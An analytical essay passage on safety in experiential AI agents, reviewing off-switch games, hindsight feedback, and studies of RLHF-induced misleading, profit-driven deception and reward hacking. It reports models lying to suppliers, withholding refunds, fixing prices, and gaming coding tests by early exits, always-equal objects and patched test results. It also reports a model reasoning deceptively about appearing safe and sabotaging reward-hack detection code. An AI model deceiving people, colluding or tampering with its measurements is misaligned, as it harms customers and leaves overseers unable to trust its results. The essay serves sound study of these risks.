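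People also can't judge every step of an agent that acts thousands of times a day, so developers would probably train a model to predict human approval. Heath tried this in the camera grid. The best version never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It was trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The short training may explain both the poor performance and the absence of cheating.

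### Keeping the agent unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) presents a design meant to make correction valuable to the agent, whereas the remedies so far are meant to make it irrelevant. In this design, a robot's objective is whatever the human wants, but it has incomplete information about what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

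Suppose a fitness assistant of this kind is considering a new running plan. It thinks the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 points to the user or to cost them 6. Starting the plan at once is worth 2 points on average, and dropping it is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, and the user can tell which kind of plan it is, the user will accept a good one and reject a bad one. Asking is therefore worth 5 points. In general, the incentive to ask is

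E[p(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the action's value to the human, p(U) is the probability that the human allows it, and E means the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this is never negative if the human always decides correctly. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might turn out either way.

The result is sensitive to human error. If the assistant's user decides wrongly a fraction e of the time, asking is worth 5 − 8e points, which is better than acting at once if e is below 37.5%. After a year, the assistant may know its user well enough to be 95% sure that a plan is good. Acting is then worth 9.2 points and asking is worth 9.5 − 9.8e, so asking is better only if the user is wrong less than about 3% of the time. This is a drawback for an agent designed to keep learning, because its incentive to accept correction shrinks as it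 learns.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore a person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. The danger is an agent that is wrongly confident. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that if programmers misspecify the possible reward functions, the agent can lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command. So the design may fail when the agent is wrong about what people want, which is when they most need to correct it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to several models of human error and finds that a robot facing a fallible human will leave its off switch enabled only if the robot is uncertain.

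But uncertainty is not enough, because the robot might disable the switch, learn what the human wants some other way, and then decide for itself. For example, an assistant that could read its user's messages might not need to ask them anything. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats this warning and also argues that an agent that treats its goal as settled will see human intervention only as interference. The agent in Silver and Sutton's two-loop version seems to be like this. It maximises its present reward function, and feedback replaces that function instead of giving the agent more information about what it was already trying to achieve.

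The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In the paper's example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

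| Computer | Value of running code for the old version | Value of running code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but cannot say which code it has, the user does best to refuse on an old computer and agree on a new one, which averages 1 point. The two average 1.75 points if the assistant asks only about new-version code and runs old-version code without asking, since the worst outcome of running old-version code is a small loss. So even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational user's aims may do best by sometimes acting without permission.

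If the assistant could tell the user everything it had observed, it could leave every decision to them. But Garber and colleagues prove that partial improvements, such as giving the user more information or letting the two exchange limited messages, sometimes make the assistant ask less often. This is a serious problem for agents that learn from long streams of data, since no user could take in a year of heart-rate readings before answering a question.

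Both papers also assume that answering an agent's questions takes none of a person's time or attention. A person whose assistant asked permission a hundred times a day would soon stop reading the questions. Designers could get an agent to accept more correction by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this would make the agent less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. These results are about ideal players and don't show how to train a neural network to have the right amount of uncertainty.

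### Eight objectives for people who change

An agent designed to satisfy its user's preferences still needs a rule for which version of those preferences to satisfy when they can change. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives for this situation, several of which resemble the remedies above. Satisfying the preferences people would have had without the agent is close to the counterfactual method, and looking only one step ahead is MONA without the overseer.

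| Objective | What the agent tries to satisfy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's preferences at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please |
| Final reward | The user's preferences at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The user's preferences at the start | Can stop users changing their minds, or make them unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | The preferences the user would have had without the agent | Gives up on helping users develop better ones, and can still allow harmful influence |
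| Constrained real-time reward | Current preferences, provided they develop as they would have without the agent | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Current preferences, one step ahead | Still allows quick manipulation such as clickbait, and limits ability |
| Privileged reward | Preferences that designers consider correct | Someone has to choose them, and pursuing them can still change the user for the worse |
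| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the user, none of whom may do worse than if the agent did nothing | May permit only doing nothing |

An agent that serves only a person's initial preferences can still change that person's later ones, and for the worse. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Left alone, he wouldn't pursue this ambition. An assistant that serves it pushes him into writing, and he comes to hate the life. The assistant keeps doing well by his original standards, even though he loses 10 points at every step by his new ones.

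The researchers designed the last objective in the table to avoid such outcomes without deciding which version of a person is right. It would protect Bob from becoming a conspiracy theorist, because the original Bob would object. But it would also stop Diana's trainer from encouraging her to exercise, because Diana on the couch objects just as strongly.

Carroll and colleagues found these faults using small invented examples, which show how each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assumed that the agent knew everyone's preferences and how they would change. This makes the results more worrying, because better measurement wouldn't solve the problem. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count.

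### Not building such agents

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues make the more radical argument that developers should not rely on making powerful agents safe. They instead propose a system without goals of its own, which they call Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

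A Scientist AI could estimate how a running plan would affect someone's heart, but it would not be rewarded for persuading them to follow the plan or for making the estimate come true. If its designers succeeded, it would have no incentive to influence the user. This would be hard to achieve because people may act on its predictions and so change what happens. Training would have to avoid rewarding it for self-fulfilling predictions.

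The main objection to a system that only predicts is that it gives up much of the benefit. A predictor could suggest experiments, but people or other machines would have to run them, and someone would still have to choose and carry out each plan. Companies would be tempted to automate that work by repeatedly asking the predictor which action would best achieve a goal and then taking it. The combined system would be an agent, and the incentives to influence people could return.

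Bengio and colleagues expect that others may build agents anyway, and suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm and block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. The limit would have to be very low. If an agent took 1,000 actions a day, each with a 1% chance of serious harm, it would cause about ten such harms a day. If the chance were one in a million, it would cause about one every three years. Such small probabilities are hardest to estimate for strategies that nobody has tried, so a cautious guardrail would often block the discoveries that Silver and Sutton hope agents will make.

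## When judging by consequences removes a reason to deceive

Silver and Sutton propose having people judge an agent's advice after seeing how it turned out. Their aim is to make agents more capable, but this feedback would also help with safety by removing one common reason to deceive people. It is a much smaller change than giving up on agents.

### What a lie earns

Let V be how well the user actually fares, B what the person giving the rating believes about V at the time, and M what someone measures later. A deceptive answer raises B without raising V. Compared with the truth, it gains:

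under approval training: B(lie) − B(truth)

under outcome training: M(lie) − M(truth)

Approval training therefore rewards any lie the judge believes, whereas outcome training rewards a lie only if it raises M. A lie won't raise M where M follows V.

Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. The assistant can admit this, and the shopper leaves, or it can claim that the cheapest set has 8K, and the shopper buys it. Ratings in this example run from 1 to 5.

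| What the assistant tells the shopper | V | B (rating after the conversation) | M (rating after using the television) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No set has 8K | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| The cheapest set has 8K | −1 | 5 | 1 |

The lie earns 2 points more than the truth under approval training and 2 points less under outcome training.

The advantage shrinks if some buyers never notice that the picture isn't 8K. If a fraction c of buyers notice and the rest still give 5, the lie earns 5 − 4c on average, which beats the truth when fewer than half of them notice. A company may also keep using immediate ratings because they arrive sooner. If these have weight w and later ratings have weight 1 − w, the lie earns

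5 − 4c(1 − w)

and beats the truth when c(1 − w) is below 0.5. With 80% of buyers noticing and 40% of the weight on immediate ratings, c(1 − w) is 0.48, so lying still pays slightly.

Bluffing is harder to discourage than lying. Suppose the listing doesn't give the resolution, and the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the set has 8K. Admitting the doubt sends the shopper elsewhere and earns 3. Claiming that the set has 8K earns 5 if the guess is right and 1 if it is wrong, which averages 3.4. So even if the later ratings were perfectly accurate, the assistant would learn to state a guess as a fact whenever the guess was more likely right than wrong.

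### Evidence that approval training teaches systems to mislead

People often reward flattery, as they did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research showing that training on such preferences sometimes makes models less truthful.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also makes a model's errors harder to spot. They trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and a small DeepSeek model to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two rewards, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people checking code tended to write only a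 few simple ones.

The researchers then gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how the judges' errors changed after the training.

| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
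| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. Each reading question had two possible answers, so the judges' 58.5% error rate was worse than chance. The trained reading model invented convincing statistics, and the programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 27% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, the models misled people far less often, as expected from the argument about V, B and M.

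Later work has undermined much of this evidence. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll) attributes a significant part of the results to major bugs. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that about 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the model that provided the reward was never given the passages. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy to more than 70%.

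The critics repeated only one of the three experiments and did not test new human judges. They accept that training on human feedback can create a reason to mislead. The original researchers replied that they left out the text deliberately to imitate weak supervision, since hurried people can't check long passages either. But the study is now poor evidence of how much ordinary approval training leads models to mislead people. It mostly shows what happens in an extreme case, where the source of reward can't check the answer and can only judge how convincing it sounds.

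### Rating advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, directly compared immediate and later feedback. In the main experiment, a chatbot advised customers choosing among three products, such as televisions or laptops. The chatbot had a list of each product's features, but the customers could see at most the prices and had to ask about the one feature they required. The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customers.

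A simulated customer talked to the chatbots of two shops and said which gave better service. With immediate feedback, the customer judged this right after the conversations. With hindsight feedback, the customer first decided what to buy and found out whether the product had the required feature. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons.

The method depends on keeping the simulated consequence separate from the conversation. The chatbot can raise B by exaggerating, because what a customer expects from a television depends on what the chatbot said about it. But the simulator predicts the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so the chatbot can change M only by changing what the customer buys.

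The researchers scored the real benefit to customers as 0 if they bought nothing and −1 if they bought something without the required feature. If they bought a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. For example, paying $1,860 for a suitable television when the cheapest was $1,438 would score 0.77. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to the same scale.

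| Feedback used in training | Customer's rating | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback were nearly as satisfied as possible, but they would have been much better off buying nothing. Training on hindsight feedback made the chatbot useful, although its customers were less satisfied. In simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice, immediate feedback also reduced the real benefit, while hindsight feedback increased it.

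Liang and colleagues then tested Llama-3-8B chatbots on 200 people. Each person shopped with one chatbot and rated it. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated their chatbot again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
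|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The study is good evidence that hindsight feedback works when a product either has a feature or doesn't. But it was an easy test, because people learned the outcome within about five minutes and the chatbots gave prewritten replies.

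A second paper by the group, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measured how often the chatbot, Llama-3-8B, made false claims. The researchers changed what the product list recorded about the required feature and counted how often the chatbot said the product had it.

| What the list recorded | Claimed the feature before approval training | Claimed it afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
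| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each row covers the same number of cases, so the list supported 73% of the chatbot's positive claims before the training and only 39% afterward. The researchers also estimated the probability the model assigned to each claim being true. They concluded that the model had not become much more confused about the truth, but had become less committed to reporting it. True but misleading statements also did more damage after the training. An answer that contained one reduced the customer's real benefit by 0.89, up from 0.49.

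Hindsight feedback seems to reduce false claims. In one example from *RLHS*, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two of three televisions had 8K, while the one trained on hindsight feedback correctly said that none did. Both kinds of training covered only shopping, but the improvement carried over to other subjects. On tests of whether a model makes up facts, Llama-3-8B scored an average of 44% before either kind of training, 43% after immediate feedback and 50% after hindsight feedback.

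### Rewards from real events

Forecasting is an easy way to train a model on real consequences, because anyone can check later whether a predicted event happened. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-32B to give probabilities for real events, using only information from before the outcome was known. The reward was a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief.

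The Brier score is one such rule. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but reports q, its expected score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when the reported probability q equals the forecaster's actual belief p. A forecaster who is 60% sure expects a score of 0.24 by saying so and 0.33 by claiming to be 90% sure. Scoring the shop assistant this way would remove its reason to bluff about the unlisted resolution, because it would score best by reporting a 60% chance.

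Training improved the model's Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, the gap between the probabilities it states and how often the events happen. The trained model forecast better than a Qwen model with seven times as many parameters.

*FutureWorld* (2026) extends this approach to events that haven't happened yet. Its software writes about 2,000 questions a day, and an agent searches for information and makes predictions. The software stores a record of what the agent did, then uses it for training once the outcome is known.

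These systems show that developers can train models on delayed, real outcomes. They are only indirect evidence about deception, because the forecasting models had no user to please. As with Scientist AI, training could also reward self-fulfilling predictions if people acted on them.

### When later feedback misses the harm

Even with an honest simulator, a chatbot can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If a simulator underestimates how often hard running injures people's knees, training would teach a fitness assistant to recommend too much running, even though nothing the assistant says can cause the error. In the shop, where outcomes depended on a few features, the chatbot's own small model worked almost as well as the larger simulator. Liang and colleagues expect that situations with longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

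A measurement can also be accurate but incomplete. In one reported failure, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said that only a $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the expensive one and found that it met the requirement, so the feedback did not reflect the missed saving. Similarly, people in the human study who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating. If a chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase, that rating would not have reflected the mistake.

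Users may still be deceived when they rate an agent later. Sharma and colleagues found about 50 cases in which Claude users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of their lives. Some lost money or damaged their relationships, and most of those who did still believed the false account. A later rating could reveal that other users regretted sending messages Claude wrote, but it would probably miss these false beliefs. If an agent has changed what its user wants, as in the example of Bob, waiting may even raise the rating.

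Some harms never reach the person giving the rating, such as when an assistant deceives someone else on the user's behalf. An agent that can tamper with the measurement can also break the link between M and V.

Choosing how long to wait before giving feedback is difficult. Liang and colleagues prove that if a judge tends to prefer better outcomes, the judge's feedback approaches an ideal judgement as the judge sees more of the consequences. But this can take a long time. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, the consequences still unseen can carry up to 73% of the total weight after 30 days, and at most 2.5% after a year.

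Waiting longer to measure a result makes it harder to tell which advice caused it. Suppose a fitness assistant gives advice every day for 90 days and earns reward only for the user's resting heart rate at the end. If one misleading answer worsens the result by a tenth of a standard deviation, a statistical test would typically need nearly 1,600 users in each group to detect the effect reliably. An assistant learning from one user would have almost no chance of connecting the result to that answer. The delayed reward would give it no reason to start flattering its user, but if earlier approval training had taught it to flatter, the habit could last for years.

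## When measured consequences reward deception

Later feedback gave the shop assistant a reason to be honest because it came from the shopper, who had to use the television. A real shop would be more likely to reward the assistant for sales or profit. Silver and Sutton list both as possible signals, and both measure consequences, but the assistant can raise them by lying.

Suppose the cheapest television earns the shop $50, and each return cancels that profit and costs another $20. If the assistant admits that no set has 8K, the shopper leaves and the shop earns nothing. If it lies, and a fraction c of buyers return the set, the shop's average earnings per sale, in dollars, are

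50(1 − c) − 20c = 50 − 70c

Lying is rewarded unless more than about 71% of buyers return the television. When the reward was the buyer's later rating, lying was no longer rewarded once half of the buyers noticed. Some people who notice a fault don't bother to return the product.

The sale happened, so the measurement (M) is accurate. But it depends on what the customer believed (B), not on how the customer fares (V). An agent can also raise a measurement without convincing anyone, by altering the measuring instrument. Outcome training can reward both deception and tampering.

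### Sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

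For each item, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both messages and chose one. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, trained the model to imitate the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning behind it. The other, text feedback, did the same and also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. The audience saw only the messages, so a simulated customer never used the product or found out whether a claim about it was true.

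Each trained model then competed against its original version on the test items. The table shows how many percentage points above 50% the trained model's win rate was.

| Setting | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Elections | 2.4 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Social media | 5.4 | 7.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

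GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content. People checked 100 of its labels and agreed with 88. The next table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged, first for the original model, then after rejection fine-tuning and after text feedback.

| Content | Qwen: original / rejection fine-tuning / text feedback | Llama: original / rejection fine-tuning / text feedback |
|---|---|---|
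| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 / 1.4 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 2.4 / 2.6 |
| Election disinformation | 5.7 / 7.0 / 7.2 | 5.1 / 6.4 / 6.4 |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7 / 30.0 / 29.9 | 23.0 / 24.5 / 25.0 |
| Social media disinformation | 1.7 / 4.0 / 4.8 | 7.8 / 6.6 / 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.6 / 1.7 / 1.9 | 1.0 / 1.2 / 1.4 |

The share of flagged outputs rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article reported at least 78.

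The biggest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, where text feedback raised the number containing disinformation from about 17 to 49. Most of the other increases are individually small enough to be due to chance. Llama's misleading pitches, for example, rose from about 23 to 27. The abstract describes this as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing and pairs it with a 6.3% gain in sales, but the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point gain, and misleading claims rose by 5.7% under that method.

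El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. The trained models mostly gained more than before, but harmful content rose in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose every time, while the other three kinds rose in five of 12 comparisons. So training on an audience's choices often increases deception, but how much depends on the audience.

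The ability to persuade carried over from the simulation to real people. When participants chose between product descriptions Llama wrote before and after training on text feedback, they picked the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulation had predicted 55.9%.

False claims can't explain much of that gain. Training increased the share of misleading pitches by about 0.3 percentage points, so even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would have added only 0.3 points. The rest must have come from style or from better honest arguments. This is encouraging for developers, since a penalty for false claims might remove most of the deception without losing many sales. But a company that tracked only sales would have no reason to add that penalty. As El and Zou point out, the public usually bears the cost of deceptive marketing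 unless a court holds the company liable.

The simulated audience probably made lying easier than in a real market, because real customers can look things up and remember who misled them. The researchers didn't train a model on real customers' choices. OpenAI's service rejected the election material when they tried to train a model on it, but they found no similar restriction on training for sales or engagement.

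### Models told to make a profit

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests larger models over a longer period. A model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and its score is the money in its bank account at the end. In another version, the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location. Andon Labs instructs the models to make money but doesn't train them on the result, so these tests show how models already behave when pursuing profit but not how training on profit would change their behavior.

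Many of these agents lie to suppliers. According to the website Claude World, Claude Opus 4.6 told a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month "exclusively from you", although it was also ordering from competitors. The supplier cut its price by 40%. On a $1,000 order, that would leave the model's balance $400 higher, just as an honestly negotiated discount would.

Later models did similar things. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5 falsely telling a supplier that it had a cheaper quote from a rival. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misrepresented terms it had agreed to, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments.

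Customers lost out too. Opus 4.6 withheld refunds and, in its review of the year, listed this as a way it had saved money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. This matters for any agent rewarded by profit, because refunds are one of the few ways a customer's bad experience reduces the seller's profit. If the television shop's assistant could refuse every return, c would be zero and each lie would earn the full $50.

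Agreements that cheat customers can also raise profits. Futurism reports that Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation.

Models also cheated one another on these agreements. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a simulation in which three models bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 then matched the lower price, and GPT-5.6 Sol asked the simulated management to punish Opus 5, but the management never intervened.

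The betrayal was profitable because a slightly lower price could win every sale. Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day and always choose the cheapest. If all three models keep to $2.15, each sells 100 bottles and makes $65. A model that charges $2.14 sells all 300 and makes $192, until the others respond. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

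How often models fix prices varies a good deal. In other business simulations at Andon Labs, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for Claude Opus 4.8. The three models tested in September 2026 didn't collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier work in which agents set prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and small changes in wording made a large difference. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), agents told to maximise profit charged $1.55 on average. When they were also told to avoid collusion, the price fell to $1.47 and the average gain in profit disappeared.

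Honesty may reduce a model's profit. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by Opus 4.8, but it made less money than earlier models. It seemed to avoid deception because of the possible consequences rather than because lying was wrong, so it might have behaved differently if it had been sure of getting away with it. But deception doesn't guarantee success. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 both deceived suppliers, yet GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 and Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235.

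Some of this conduct may depend on models recognising the test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised it was in a simulation and recalled details from the paper describing that simulation. It also suspected that customer complaints were test questions and that its trading partners were fake. These tests therefore can't show how often models would lie in a real business.

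They do show that recent models can produce profitable lies and sometimes do so without being asked. That makes training on profit riskier, because if the runs in which a model lies earn more, training will make lying more common unless something else in the reward penalises it.

### Altering the measurement

A coding agent can often access the tests that measure its success, because they usually run on the same computer as its program. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) examined what else a model learns when it takes advantage of this. The researchers gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were open to those methods. They rewarded the model for passing the tests.

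Three tricks let the model earn the reward for a working program without writing one. It could end the test run early with the exit code for success, so that tests it would have failed never finished. It could return an object programmed to count as equal to anything, so that any comparison with the right answer succeeded. Or it could add a file that changed the test results before the grading software read them.

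At the same point in training that the model learned to cheat in this way, it began to behave worse on tests of other misconduct that nobody had trained it to commit. When people asked about its goals, roughly half of its answers involved deceptive reasoning about how to appear safe. In one case, it reasoned that its real goal was to hack into Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. It also cooperated with malicious people in invented scenarios.

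Ordinary safety training only partly fixed this. The model behaved well in conversations like those used in the training, but it continued to misbehave when working as an agent. A developer who tested it only in conversation might have thought the problem was gone.

Instructions during training that told the model cheating on the tests was acceptable worked much better. Other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers think that training a model to do something it has learned to regard as wrong also makes it more likely to do other wrong things. On this account, if the instructions permit the cheating, the model can learn to cheat without associating it with other misconduct. Dalrymple blames this technique, called inoculation prompting, for Claude's ruthlessness in simulated businesses.

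The new framing limits how far the habit spreads, but it doesn't fix the measurement, and the programs still don't work. It would also suit an experiential agent poorly, because real people depend on the agent while it learns. A developer can honestly tell a model that cheating on a practice task harms nobody, but telling a fitness assistant that it may falsify a user's heart rate would permit it to deceive a real person about their health.

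Because the researchers taught the model the tricks and chose tasks where the tricks would work, the study can't show how often ordinary training leads to this kind of cheating. It is good evidence of what can happen once a model starts cheating. A model could also learn such tricks from text on the internet, which now includes published research on reward hacking.

Agents may also try to learn how a measurement works before altering it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents' main motive in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to be learning how it scored them.

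### Which signals reward deception

Two tests help sort the signals Silver and Sutton suggest: whether the signal depends on what somebody believes, and whether the agent can access the instrument that records it.

| Signal | Does it depend on someone's belief? | Can the agent reach the instrument? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit and sales | Yes, on what customers and suppliers believe | Yes, if it keeps the accounts or handles refunds |
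| Likes | Yes, on what readers believe | Yes, if it can open accounts and like its own posts |
| Exam results | Partly: an examiner has to judge an essay, but software can mark multiple-choice answers | Rarely in a supervised exam, more easily in one taken on the student's own computer |
| Resting heart rate | No | Often, because the readings pass through the phone on which the assistant runs |
| Strength of a material | No | Yes, if it controls the laboratory equipment |
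| Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere | No | Hardly, because many independent stations measure it |

The answers depend partly on how developers build the system. If a watch sent its readings straight to a server that the fitness assistant couldn't change, the assistant couldn't edit the numbers, but it could still get someone fitter to wear the watch. A language tutor with no access to the exam could still teach a student to memorise an impressive essay that the student didn't understand, and the examiner might believe that the student could write.

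Atmospheric carbon dioxide is the hardest of these signals to fake, but it is nearly useless for training a single agent. An agent that prevented a million tonnes of emissions would lower the concentration by about one ten-thousandth of a part per million, far too little to detect. A developer would more likely reward the agent for lowering a factory's reported emissions. That more practical signal would fail both tests, because the agent might control the factory's sensors and the report would have to convince an inspector.

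Some signals are both useful and hard to fake. Turtel and colleagues trained forecasting models by scoring each forecast against a real event that the model couldn't influence. AlphaProof's reward came from software that checked every step of a proof, so a persuasive but invalid argument earned nothing. In both cases, the agent had no customer to convince and could normally increase its reward only by doing the task better.

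Whether outcome training discourages deception depends on how the outcome is measured. The training removes the reward for fooling a judge who sees only the agent's answer, but instead rewards fooling whoever controls the measurement or tampering with the measuring instrument. Deception earns nothing if no one's beliefs affect the measurement and the agent can't reach the instrument. The agent may still do harm openly. For example, an agent rewarded for lengthening a user's sleep could do so by sedating them.

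If a company has to use profit as the reward, it can add a penalty for deception. If a lie earns $50 and the penalty for being caught is $5,000, lying loses money on average once the company catches more than 1% of lies. But an agent that learns by trial and error might tell a hundred lies before its first penalty. The penalty would also give the agent a reason to deceive auditors, so they should check its claims against the product itself rather than the agent's records.

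## Whether real-world time slows self-improvement

Silver and Sutton's third safety claim is that waiting for real-world results, such as those from drug trials, may give developers more time to find and fix faults. Whether it does depends on how much of AI's own improvement involves such waiting.

### How waiting limits a project

Suppose AI makes a share p of a project s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole project becomes

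1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

times faster. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law.

A drug programme with four years of design and six years of trials would have a p of 0.4. If AI made design 100 times faster, design would take about two weeks and the whole programme would take 6.04 years, making it only about 1.7 times faster. Even instant design would save just two more weeks.

AI could speed up a project much more when less of the work has to wait. It could make the whole project up to 20 times faster if only 5% of the work depends on the world's pace, and up to 100 times faster if only 1% does.

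The formula describes one project at a time. A company could develop 100 drugs side by side and finish them all in about six years, but five successive generations of a drug, each starting from the results of the one before, would take about 30 years. Self-improvement is also sequential, because each version of an AI helps build the next, so how much real-world time slows it depends on how long each generation takes.

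Just before their safety discussion, Silver and Sutton also predict that agents will speed up science by running their own experiments in materials science, medicine and hardware design, and will develop new drugs and technologies "at an unprecedented pace". This is compatible with their prediction about real-world time slowing self-improvement, since a programme cut from ten years to six would be unusually fast and still consist mostly of waiting. But the more agents speed up science, the less delay real-world experiments would provide.

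Waiting for real-world results also slows AI systems that don't learn from experience. A model with frozen weights that designs a drug has to wait for the same trials. Learning from experience would slow AI down only if it replaced a faster way of improving.

### How fast AI research is moving

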